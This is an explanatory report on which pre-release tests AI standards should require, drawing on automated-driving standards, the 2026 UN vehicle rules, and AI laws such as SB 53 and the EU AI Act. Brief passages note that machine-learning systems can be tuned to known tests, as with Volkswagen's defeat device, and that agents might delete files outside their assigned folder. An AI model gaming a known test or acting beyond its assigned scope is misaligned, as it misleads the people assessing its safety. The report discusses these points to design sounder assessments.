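# Which tests an AI standard should require before release: formal methods, simulation, closed-course and public-road testing

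## What a testing requirement is and where the driving standards come from

A testing requirement is a clause in a standard or a law that specifies which kinds of test a developer must complete before releasing a product. The most detailed examples come from automated driving. The tests a company must complete before its driverless shuttle carries passengers around a town centre, for instance, depend on a few terms that engineers use in a fixed sense and on a small set of documents that the car industry has developed since 2011.

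### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, while validation checks that it meets its users' needs and is safe enough in its intended use.

A shuttle can pass the first check and fail the second. Its specification might require it to detect an adult pedestrian at 40 metres, by day and by night, on dry and wet roads, and it might pass tests of every combination. In its first week of service, a man in a pale coat could step off the kerb with the low sun behind him, and the cameras could fail to detect him. The shuttle would still meet its specification, which didn't cover pale clothing against a low sun.

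The example adapts one from *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a paper by engineers from eleven companies, including BMW, Intel and Baidu. They point out that nobody can foresee every combination of sun angle, clothing and objects that might hide a pedestrian. They contrast this with throttle-by-wire, in which electronics replace the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine. The danger in that system is torque at the wheels that the driver did not request, and engineers can specify checkable measures against it, such as duplicate pedal sensors and duplicate processors. For automated driving, Wood and colleagues want validation as well as such measures, meaning a statistical argument that covers situations nobody listed. This leaves some risk of crashes, which they compare to the residual risk society already accepts from airbags and new medicines.

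Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" to mean scoring a model on held-out data during training, which is a much narrower activity. A requirement that covers AI developers should specify which meaning applies.

### Four ways to produce evidence

A V&V method is a way of producing evidence for verification or validation. Formal methods are mathematical techniques that prove or disprove a stated property of a model of the system, for example that the shuttle's software never commands acceleration while a door is open. A proof covers every state of the model, but it holds for the real shuttle only to the extent that the model matches the shuttle.

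Simulation runs all or part of the system in a virtual environment. Engineers can replay a near-collision thousands of times with small changes without hurting anyone, but errors in the simulated sensors, tyres or pedestrians carry over into the results.

In closed-course testing, testers run the physical vehicle on a site closed to the public, often with dummies or robot-driven targets. They control what happens there, but each run takes time and they can stage only some of what a town centre contains.

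Public-road testing means driving a vehicle in ordinary traffic before its general release, usually with a safety driver aboard. It exposes the vehicle to unscripted events, but testers have to wait for rare ones to occur.

In UN texts, simulation appears as virtual testing, closed-course testing as track testing, and public-road testing as real-world testing.

### What the tests are about

The tests evaluate an automated driving system (ADS). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO)'s *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) defines an ADS as hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The driving task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

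Engineers also grade automation on a scale of levels from the engineering society SAE. At levels 1 and 2, the system assists a driver who stays responsible. At level 3, the system drives, and a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At level 4, within stated conditions, the system needs no such person and can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. The shuttle is a level 4 system.

Those stated conditions are the system's operational design domain, or ODD. They cover the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which the developer designed it. Wood and colleagues give the example of a "traffic jam pilot" that works on roads with separated carriageways, up to 60 km/h, behind another vehicle, in daylight, without rain and above freezing point. It does not change lanes or drive through construction sites. The ODD determines much of what the developer must test. If the shuttle's ODD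 excludes snow, the developer need not show that the shuttle drives well in snow, but must show that it detects snow and responds safely.

Testers work through scenarios within the ODD. A scenario is a sequence of events, with specific parameters, that the system must handle. For example, a cyclist swerves around a parked van 25 metres ahead while the shuttle travels at 30 km/h. Each change to the distance or speed makes a new test.

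A safety case is a structured argument, with claims and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO adds that the claim must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and ties it to a given driving feature in a given environment. Test results alone are not a safety case. Wood and colleagues combine tests with audits of the development process and analysis of the design, because these reveal some weaknesses that road tests do not.

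### Standards, regulations and permission to sell

A standard is an agreed technical document, usually the work of a committee of experts at a private body such as ISO. Three legal situations are easy to confuse:

- A voluntary standard binds nobody by itself. A company follows it by choice, or because a customer or insurer insists.
- A standard cited in law is the same document after a legislature or agency has pointed to it. Following it then becomes a duty, or an accepted way to show that one has met a duty.
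- A regulation is binding text that a public authority adopts itself, such as the UN regulations of 2026 on automated driving.

Names do not always help. The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are regulations.

Jurisdictions differ in whether the standard or the law comes first. In an essay on AI safety standards written when the EU AI Act was still a proposal, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe the usual American path: industry experts converge on a practice, a private body turns it into a standard, and the government then cites the standard in a rule. In the EU, the legislature often passes a law in general terms first, and standards bodies then fill in the detail. Both paths have problems. Industry employees make up much of the committees, so companies can end up writing their own obligations. Many standards also cost hundreds of dollars to read, although those that US regulations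 incorporate are free to view.

A standard can be binding in practice before any law cites it, through trade agreements, government purchasing, or contracts between firms (Cihon 2019, *Standards for AI Governance*). Cihon counts ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, as enforced because manufacturers need it to meet safety regulations and import criteria.

Vehicle laws also differ in when the authority examines the evidence. Under type approval, used in the EU and Japan, an authority examines a product type and approves it before anyone may sell it. The manufacturer submits documents and sample vehicles, and a designated test organisation runs or witnesses tests. Under self-certification, used in the United States, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the rules and sells them without prior permission. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, can later buy vehicles,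 test them and order a recall.

The same list of tests is used differently in the two systems. Under type approval, an official uses it to decide what to examine before granting approval, and Wood and colleagues expect the approval body and the manufacturer to agree on which tests count. Under self-certification, the results may go unread until something goes wrong. A requirement written for that system therefore needs to specify which records the developer must keep, and the records must be detailed enough for an investigator to reconstruct the tests years later.

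### Faults, and hazards without a fault

Six numbered documents recur in any discussion of the shuttle, but they do not all have the same force. A full ISO standard, a Technical Specification (TS) and a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which ISO uses to publish a text quickly, can all contain requirements. A Technical Report (TR), as the software company eSOL notes in its overview of the field, contains only information, so a law that cited one would give the developer nothing to comply with.

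| Document | Date | Kind | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2011, second edition 2018 | Standard | Hazards from faults in electronics and software |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 (PAS in 2019) | Standard | Hazards without a fault |
| ISO/TR 4804 | 2020, withdrawn 2025 | Technical Report | Design and V&V of automated driving |
| UL 4600 | 2020 | Standard | Contents of the safety case |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | PAS | AI components in road vehicles |
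| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Technical Specification | Successor to ISO/TR 4804 |

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm would be (severity, S1 to S3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter (exposure, E1 to E4), and how hard it is for a person to avert the harm (controllability, C1 to C3). These ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, and the standard requires stricter development and testing at higher levels.

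*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) includes the full table, in which the level depends on the sum of the three numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM, for ordinary quality management. A fault that could kill (S3) in a situation that comes up all the time (E4) totals 8, level B, in a car whose driver can easily correct it (C1). In a shuttle with nobody at the wheel (C3), the same fault totals 10, level D, so removing the driver makes the same component more demanding to build.

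BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 26262 treats a system free of faults as free of risk, and that engineers found this to be untrue once advanced driving systems arrived. For example, a camera can work as designed and still miss a pedestrian. ISO 21448 covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), along with misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee. The 2019 version covered only levels 1 and 2 of driving automation. The full standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), includes a clause on recommending a system for release.

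Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm applied both standards to a level 2 feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on divided highways with clear lane markings, and got different results. Under ISO 26262, they rated unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible at level 2. Under ISO 21448, they found that the AI perception software could misclassify a road as suitable and prompt the driver to let go. They rated that hazard S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, which meant it needed further assessment. A requirement that cited only ISO 26262 would have allowed the feature with no special safety work.

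### From an industry paper to an ISO specification

Neither standard explained how to test a vehicle that drives itself. In 2019, Wood and colleagues wrote that no development standard for automated driving existed, and they set out to summarise design and V&V methods for levels 3 and 4. Their target was a "positive risk balance", meaning fewer or milder crashes overall than the average human driver would have, even if the system did slightly worse in some rare situations. They said the paper was not a standard, and each company reserved the right to take its own approach.

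It became an ISO document within about eighteen months. Jack Weast of Intel told the software firm Jama Software that the group would take the paper, clean it up, strip out the commentary and put the technical content into ISO's format. The contents list of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020), which is ISO/TR 4804, bears this out. It keeps the paper's five V&V challenges almost word for word:

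- proving safety statistically when no driver intervenes
- handing control back to a person
- scenarios nobody yet knows
- the number of hardware and software variants
- components based on machine learning

ISO did change one heading, adding the avoidance of unreasonable risk alongside the positive risk balance, so being safer than the average driver was no longer the only aim.

ISO/TS 5083 replaced the report in April 2025 and added requirements. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes it as extending ISO 26262's principles to vehicles in which the driver is no longer the fallback. The specification applies to buses, so it would cover the shuttle. Developers now define their own risk acceptance criteria, and the positive risk balance remains as one "example solution" among several. Examples fill most of the document, so anyone who wants a fixed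 list of compulsory test methods will probably have to write their own. The main text ends around page 38, and more than a hundred pages of informative annexes follow.

ISO also exempts any system that was already in operation or under development when ISO/TS 5083 was published. If the shuttle company began work on its system in 2023, the document does not apply to that system unless a law or contract removes the exemption. ISO marked the document for revision in December 2025, eight months after publishing it. At this pace, references quickly become outdated. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still lists ISO/TR 4804 as the guidance on verification and validation for automated driving, a year after ISO withdrew it. A law that names a particular edition could become outdated in the same way.

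UL 4600 came from the American safety organisation UL and starts from the safety case. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, a developer may choose any sensors, computers and logic. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University explained there that the standard fixes how the developer argues that the result is safe. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* calls it a framework that other standards fit into. Most teams will use ISO 26262 within it, though UL 4600 does not require them to. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) uses both standards to cover what the earlier ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 leave open at automation levels 3 to 5.

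ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI inside the vehicle. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, applies ISO/PAS 8800 only to the trained model. Everything else stays under ISO 26262, including a conventional program that prepares the model's input, even though that program is part of the AI system. ISO 21448 also applies where complex sensors are involved, so the shuttle's pedestrian detector would need all three standards.

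### The driving standards as a model for other AI

Several authors have presented these documents as examples for AI developers in general. In April 2019, Cihon wrote that safety standards such as ISO 26262 do not apply to the process of cutting-edge AI research, but that new standards could be modeled on them. Cihon doubted that this would happen without a concerted effort, because basic research is far removed from any customer who could insist on such standards.

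Khlaaf proposed applying the operational design domain (ODD) from driving standards to AI systems, including generative models, in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (March 2023). Khlaaf's employer, the security firm Trail of Bits, repeated the proposal in a June 2023 submission to the US government. The firm argued that an audit has to measure a system against verifiable claims about what it is supposed to do, and that narrow benchmarks do not supply those claims.

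Interest in the safety case came a little later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) cites UL 4600. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that car developers can build on ISO 26262, while frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) lacks relevant standards. UL's *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* recommends the automotive approach for robots, although UL has a commercial interest in its wider use. ISO and its sister body IEC address verification and validation for all kinds of AI systems in ISO/IEC 42119-3.

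Some of the vocabulary of driving standards applies easily to AI. Any developer can write a specification, check a system against it, and argue a case for a stated use. The ODD is harder to apply. A shuttle company can list streets, speeds and weather, and can build a vehicle that stops outside those conditions. People bring a general-purpose model new tasks every day, and the model has no equivalent of pulling over. Its developer would have to decide which uses to make claims about, and then either block the rest or admit that it has not tested them. Controllability is also hard to apply to software agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision. If the user sees an action only after the agent has taken it, the agent is more like the driverless shuttle than a car with a driver, and by the logic of ISO 26262 it would need stricter treatment.

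## How binding to make the requirement

A clause can list the right tests and still leave the developer free to skip them. If the shuttle company skips closed-course testing, the authority might refuse approval, the company might have to record its reasons, or there might be no consequence, depending on the clause's wording. Road-vehicle documents use four forms of clause: a fixed test with a pass mark, a table of methods graded by risk, a duty to present evidence in a safety case, and non-binding guidance.

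### A fixed test with a pass mark

The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards take this form largely because the Motor Vehicle Safety Act requires each standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated "in objective terms". Companies certify their own compliance, so a company and NHTSA must be able to apply the same procedure separately and get the same answer. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade body for carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles, stressed this point when NHTSA asked for comments on the new UN rules.

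Standard No. 126, which covers electronic stability control, is a good example. Stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. In the test, the car travels at 80 km/h while a machine turns the steering wheel one way, swings it the other way, holds it there for half a second and returns it to the centre. One second later, the car must be rotating at no more than 35% of its peak rate, and after 1.75 seconds at no more than 20%. A car could pass that part by barely responding to the wheel, so the standard also requires vehicles up to 3,500 kg to have moved at least 1.83 metres sideways about a second after the steering starts, and sets a minimum for heavier vehicles too.

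A clause like this makes two cars easy to compare and a failure hard to dispute, because NHTSA can repeat the manoeuvre itself. But it sets only the result the car must achieve and lets the manufacturer choose how to test for it. A US manufacturer may certify a car based on calculations or simulation, provided it takes reasonable care. A drafter who wants the developer to run closed-course tests has to require them separately.

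Developers can also tailor a system to a test they know in advance. US regulators announced in 2015 that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and to run their emissions controls fully only during it. With machine learning, this can happen without any intent to cheat. If a standard always uses the same dummy, crossing from the right at walking pace, engineers will include that situation in the training data, and the shuttle may improve more there than with real pedestrians.

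Fixed tests also become outdated. On 3 June 2026, NHTSA published fourteen final rules that remove obsolete text from its standards and related regulations, including the standard on roof strength, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Earlier in the year, NHTSA had asked the public which requirements and test procedures no longer serve a safety purpose. Driverless designs make the problem worse, because NHTSA's research on adapting the standards found that some procedures depend on actions by a human driver. For example, a test that starts with a machine turning the steering wheel cannot be run on a shuttle that has no steering wheel.

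### A table of methods graded by risk

ISO 26262 ties methods to its integrity levels, A to D. Its part on software has tables with a row for each technique and a column for each level. A double plus marks a technique as highly recommended at that level, a single plus marks it as recommended, and a small "o" means there is no recommendation for or against it. The rows below come from the 2018 edition's table on verifying software units, the smallest separately testable pieces of a program.

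| Technique | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through (the author leads colleagues through the code) | ++ | + | o | o |
| Inspection (a formal review with set roles and checklists) | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Semi-formal verification | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
| Tests based on requirements | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Fault injection (causing errors on purpose) | + | + | + | ++ |

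Formal verification gets at most a single plus, and at levels A and B the standard makes no recommendation for or against it. A team writing the shuttle's emergency braking software at level D can therefore conform without any mathematical proof.

Even a double plus does not make a technique mandatory. The techniques in this table are alternatives, and the team has to choose a suitable combination, prefer those with the higher grade, and justify the combination as sufficient. It may also use a technique that the table does not list. A double plus is probably harder to ignore in practice, since a level D team that skips inspection can expect an assessor to ask why, and doing the inspection may be easier than justifying its omission.

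This form suits a field where the techniques are well known and the risk is easy to grade, and it lets engineers depart from the list for a good reason. However, the grades reflect a committee's judgement at one date, and the techniques suit software that people write line by line. Inspecting the code of the shuttle's pedestrian detector would reveal little about which pedestrians it misses, because that depends on a very large number of numerical weights set during training.

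### Required evidence inside a safety case

UL 4600 sets out what the safety case must address and lets the developer choose the tests. Its items come in four grades. The developer must cover every mandatory item and may omit a required item only if it cannot apply to the product. The developer may omit a highly recommended item by giving a written reason, and recommended items are optional.

UL 4600 has a chapter on verification, validation and testing, but it doesn't set a number of road miles or a pass mark for road tests. The developer has to argue that its chosen methods support the claims in its safety case. If a shuttle company uses simulation to support a claim that its vehicle detects pedestrians against a low sun, it has to show that the simulated camera reproduces glare. Under ISO 26262's tables, a team has to explain why its set of techniques is suitable, and UL 4600 also requires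 it to explain why the results are enough to support a particular claim about a particular vehicle.

This kind of clause can outlast changes in technology, since it names no sensor, tool or test track. Its weakness is that the developer writes the argument and selects the evidence. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some thirty years. They treated the work as paperwork and missed the hazard that a careful analysis would have revealed.

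UL 4600 guards against this by listing common pitfalls for each topic, which a reviewer can check the argument against, and by requiring an assessment from someone independent of the development team. Both measures help only if the reviewer understands the system well enough to notice what the developer left out.

### Guidance without obligations

In March 2026 SAE published J3321, a report on verifying and validating AI in road vehicles. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes it as "an information report with no mandatory requirements", so a company can ignore it without breaking any rule.

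Because J3321 imposes no obligations, SAE can use it to cover practices that have no agreed threshold yet. It covers AI inside the vehicle and AI that engineers use to build the vehicle, such as software that labels training images automatically. It also covers generative AI that writes code, test scenarios or benchmarks, and SAE notes that this output needs its own verification. If the shuttle company asks a language model for a thousand pedestrian scenarios, someone has to check that they are physically possible and resemble what happens in a town centre. A drafter could turn that advice into a duty later, once experience shows how to check compliance.

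The four forms differ most in what happens when a developer leaves out a test:

| Form of clause | Example | Consequence of leaving out a test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test with a pass mark | US federal vehicle safety standards | Under type approval, no approval. Under self-certification, a recall if the vehicle later fails |
| Table of methods | ISO 26262 | The developer must justify the remaining combination |
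| Evidence in a safety case | UL 4600 | The assessor decides whether the argument still holds |
| Guidance | SAE J3321 | None, unless a contract or a law adds one |

### What the UN rules of 2026 require

In June 2026, governments at WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, voted for UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, both of which rely mainly on the safety case. The two texts contain the same technical requirements and cover automation levels 3 to 5.

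The texts begin with what the system must achieve. It must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", its driving must not cause collisions, and it must obey the traffic rules wherever it operates. None of these requirements sets a numerical threshold. According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the texts depend less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management and safety case, and on monitoring and reporting.

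A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for assigning responsibility for safety, looking for hazards, controlling suppliers and handling product changes. Auditors examine it separately from any vehicle. The shuttle company would have to show, for example, who can stop a software release and how the relevant engineers learn of a fault in a supplier's camera.

The manufacturer must also show that its test environments are credible. For simulation, it must show that the results are accurate enough to support the conclusions drawn. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that, shortly before the vote, the drafters proposed a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

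The safety case has three parts: a description of the system, a safety concept that explains how the design deals with hazards, and an argument made of claims and evidence. It must cover normal driving, critical situations such as an imminent collision, and failures such as the loss of a sensor. Someone independent must review it. It then goes to the approval authority or, in some jurisdictions under the Global Technical Regulation, to a designated assessor, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The authority may run its own confirmatory tests but does not have to.

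After release, the manufacturer must notify the authority promptly of critical occurrences and report periodically on wider trends. The vehicle must carry a data recorder so that investigators can reconstruct an event. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, reports that the rules also exclude systems that modify themselves by learning in real time. Such learning could soon make the shuttle on the road differ from the one in the safety case.

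### Whether all three test environments are compulsory

Summaries of the rules disagree on how binding the testing requirement is. According to UN News (2026), UNECE, the UN body to which WP.29 belongs, listed what manufacturers must demonstrate "through simulation, track testing, and real-world trials". GlobalAutoRegs also describes all three as required in its summary of the Global Technical Regulation. Inside Global Tech, which is written by lawyers, says only that validation "is expected to include" them.

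The wording of No. 185 gives some support to each reading. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes paragraph 8.3.2.1.2, under which the assessor must check whether results from "all pillars", meaning virtual, track and real-world tests, together cover enough situations to back up the safety case. This wording presupposes results from each pillar, but the threshold applies to the total, with no minimum for any one pillar. The paragraph does not specify what happens if a manufacturer submits no track results.

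Manufacturers will most likely have to submit some evidence from all three environments, but the share of each will remain open to argument. The shuttle company could do nearly all its testing in simulation if the assessor accepted that a few weeks on a track and in traffic covered what simulation missed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports combining the three but complains that the text contains no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer cannot tell when it has finished.

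No. 185 requires the manufacturer to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind its claim to have covered the operational design domain (ODD). Miles alone would not satisfy that requirement, but road driving remains one of the three sources of evidence, and the manufacturer proposes its own targets. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring test coverage, also writes that under No. 185 "miles driven is not evidence", a stronger claim than the paragraphs it quotes support.

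A drafter who wants all three environments should avoid this uncertainty with wording such as: "The developer shall submit results from simulation, closed-course testing and public-road testing. The developer may omit one of these only if the assessor confirms in writing that the other results cover the same scenarios." The second sentence keeps some flexibility but leaves the decision to the assessor, who must record it.

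### When and where the UN rules bind anyone

There are two texts because countries work under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 Agreement can approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. The 1998 Agreement also accommodates countries that rely on self-certification, such as the United States, and provides for shared technical rules without shared approvals.

Twelve parties to the 1998 Agreement, including the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, established Global Technical Regulation No. 26 by consensus on 24 June 2026, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Their vote did not bind any manufacturer. Canada, for instance, still has to pass its own regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to begin a national process to incorporate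 all or part of the text. A party that concludes it cannot do so sends WP.29 a written explanation.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, which lets a regulation be adopted without a vote by the parties. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by 30 January 2027. If there were sixty parties, thirteen would have to object to stop it. A party can also accept the regulation but announce that it will not apply it yet, and the regulation then does not enter into force there. As of December 2026, No. 185 is still a draft, although many announcements described both texts as adopted in June.

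The official guidance may be adopted after the rule takes effect. A UN working group is preparing a document with explanations and examples, which will add no obligations. It can be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). If No. 185 enters into force on schedule, the first assessors will have to interpret phrases such as "reasonable coverage" with only a draft to help them. Some governments wanted to finish the document sooner, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

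In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the country's national regulation builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation but adds more detailed provisions to fit its regulatory system, according to GlobalAutoRegs. She welcomed the UN text but said more work was needed. The extra detail gives manufacturers less to dispute with the authority, but a safety case accepted elsewhere may not be enough in China, which reduces the benefit of a common text.

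### The dispute over safety cases in the United States

In January 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on the draft, and the replies include most of the arguments for and against this form of clause. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported ratification but objected to much of the content. Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing and advocacy organisation, welcomed the safety case but wanted outside checks. AAMVA (2026), the association of state and provincial officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supported the draft and wanted additions.

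The Alliance argued that nobody can test whether a system matches a "competent and careful human driver", because the text defines no baseline and no way to show equivalence. It made a similar objection to the rule that the system's driving must not cause collisions, because the rule makes no allowance for blocked sensors or the limits of braking. Consumer Reports agreed that the comparison with a human is insufficient without objective criteria.

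Consumer Reports concluded that NHTSA should give priority to completing enforceable standards, while the Alliance preferred to rely for now on the absence of "unreasonable risk". That phrase has a long history in US law, but like the phrase it would replace, it sets no numerical threshold. Consumer Reports noted that NHTSA mostly decides what counts as unreasonable through enforcement, after vehicles are on the road.

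The Alliance also called the draft both too vague and too prescriptive. The two complaints can both be true, because the draft specifies the process in detail, down to the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation tools, but leaves the final threshold open. Any rule based on safety cases will tend to do the same, because an authority that cannot say in advance what result is good enough will want to know a lot about how the company reached its result.

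The sharpest disagreement is over who reviews the safety case. Consumer Reports warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" under US self-certification and asked for independent assessment by the agency or outside experts. AAMVA went further and proposed approval before release, third-party review and public summaries of each safety case.

The Alliance replied that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases at the depth the draft expects, and that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the infrastructure for review before release. It also noted that the draft sets no deadline for a decision and no route of appeal. It asked NHTSA to accept reviewers from inside the company who are suitably separate from the development team, and to check documents through audits.

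The shortage of assessors is a serious objection, but it supports the Alliance's solution less than the Alliance suggests. If outsiders cannot yet judge a safety case, one that only insiders have reviewed deserves less trust, and the authority has more reason to keep some fixed tests that it can run itself. An SAE proposal from April 2026 would also help. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would let an authority identify scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request further tests. An assessor needs less expertise to ask about a missing scenario, such as a child on a scooter, than to evaluate an entire safety case.

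In US civil lawsuits, the other side can demand internal documents, and the Alliance asked for legal protection because it fears that courts will treat a company's own safety analysis as an admission. The request is self-interested, but a company that expects its safety case to appear in court does have a reason to leave out doubts. A drafter has to decide who may read the safety case and for what purpose, or the requirement may make safety cases less candid.

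Both sides' positions on the choice of legal instrument are compatible with keeping fixed tests and adding a separate duty to document a safety case. The Alliance argued that such a duty does not belong in a federal safety standard, which has to concern vehicle performance, and would fit better in a separate regulation. Consumer Reports insisted that submitting a safety case must not excuse a manufacturer from the federal standards.

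The motoring federation FIA was cautious about the UN rules for another reason. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), advocacy director Stefano Ammirati welcomed the rules as the start of an evolving framework but not as "the definitive validation of this technology".

### Combining the forms, for vehicles and for other AI

The European Union already combines different forms of requirement. Its 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles contains performance requirements and tests but, according to its preamble, such systems are too complex for these alone. The manufacturer must therefore also supply documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The regulation includes parameters for the traffic scenarios and criteria for assessing the documentation.

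For the shuttle, this combination makes sense. A few fixed tests, such as stopping for a pedestrian dummy at set speeds, would let the town compare suppliers' results. The safety case would cover the situations that no fixed list can contain. A table of methods could apply to the conventional software, such as the door controls, where engineers know which techniques work.

The same division can help with other AI systems, but in different proportions. Fixed tests suit a narrow question, such as whether a software agent ever deletes files outside its assigned folder, but no fixed test could cover everything a general-purpose model might do. A developer that knows the exact tasks in advance can train on them, so the assessor should keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly.

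In a table of methods, the risk level determines which column applies, and in ISO 26262 that level depends partly on exposure. The developer of a general-purpose model would struggle to estimate exposure before release, because nobody yet knows how often people will use the model to manage a pension or diagnose a rash. A table is more practical for an agent with one stated job.

The safety case transfers most easily, but its weaknesses transfer too. Carmakers say no authority can yet assess a safety case for a vehicle built to drive within a stated domain, and a model with no such domain would be harder to assess. A requirement for general-purpose models should therefore specify who the assessor is, what access to the system they get, and whether they can demand further tests. Otherwise, the developer alone would decide whether its evidence was good enough.

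## What AI laws and standards now require before release

General AI rules are less specific about test methods than the driving rules. Some laws only require developers to describe their own approach. The EU AI Act requires tests, but for most systems it does not specify which kind. The most detailed text, a draft from ISO and IEC, describes formal methods and simulation at length but does not require either.

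### State laws that leave the method to the developer

In California, the developer chooses the method and must then follow it. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it "approaches" a list of subjects that includes the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards against that risk, and the use of outside assessors. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

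The list does not include any kind of test. One developer could ask its model a few hundred multiple-choice questions about viruses, while another could spend weeks measuring whether its model helps novices with laboratory work. Both would comply if they described their approach truthfully and followed it.

The developer must carry out the testing it describes. If it commits in its framework to having outside experts attack each model before release, skipping that step breaks the law and can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Because the developer in effect writes its own testing requirement, it has a reason to promise little.

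SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so voluntary guidance can become binding once a developer commits to it. California is still working out how to implement the law, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the state's choices will affect AI rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

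New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 had a more concrete requirement that developers record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's. The replication wording is still worth borrowing because it lets others check a developer's tests without prescribing which tests to run.

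Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that the laws in all three states focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on publishing safety frameworks. These frameworks are more like the safety management system in the UN vehicle rules than a safety case, because they don't have to include an argument that a particular model is safe.

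### The EU AI Act's duty to test

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main testing requirements to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring credit and grading exams. The second is AI that serves as a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices.

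The shuttle falls outside these duties because motor vehicles belong to a separate part of Annex I. The recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, describe systems in that part as "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act. Vehicle law is to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

For systems that the Act does cover, Article 9 requires developers to run tests that help them choose suitable safety measures. The tests must also ensure that the systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose". Developers may test at any stage, but they must test before release. They must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. They may also test in real-world conditions under Article 60, but Article 9 does not require this.

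Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Before testing, it might decide that the software may reject at most 5% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters would interview. Because the limit must be set before testing, the company can't raise it to 8% after seeing a result of 7%. A probabilistic threshold also suits machine learning, since no such system gets every case right. But the company must choose the 5% limit itself, and it also chooses whether to test on past, invented or live applications.

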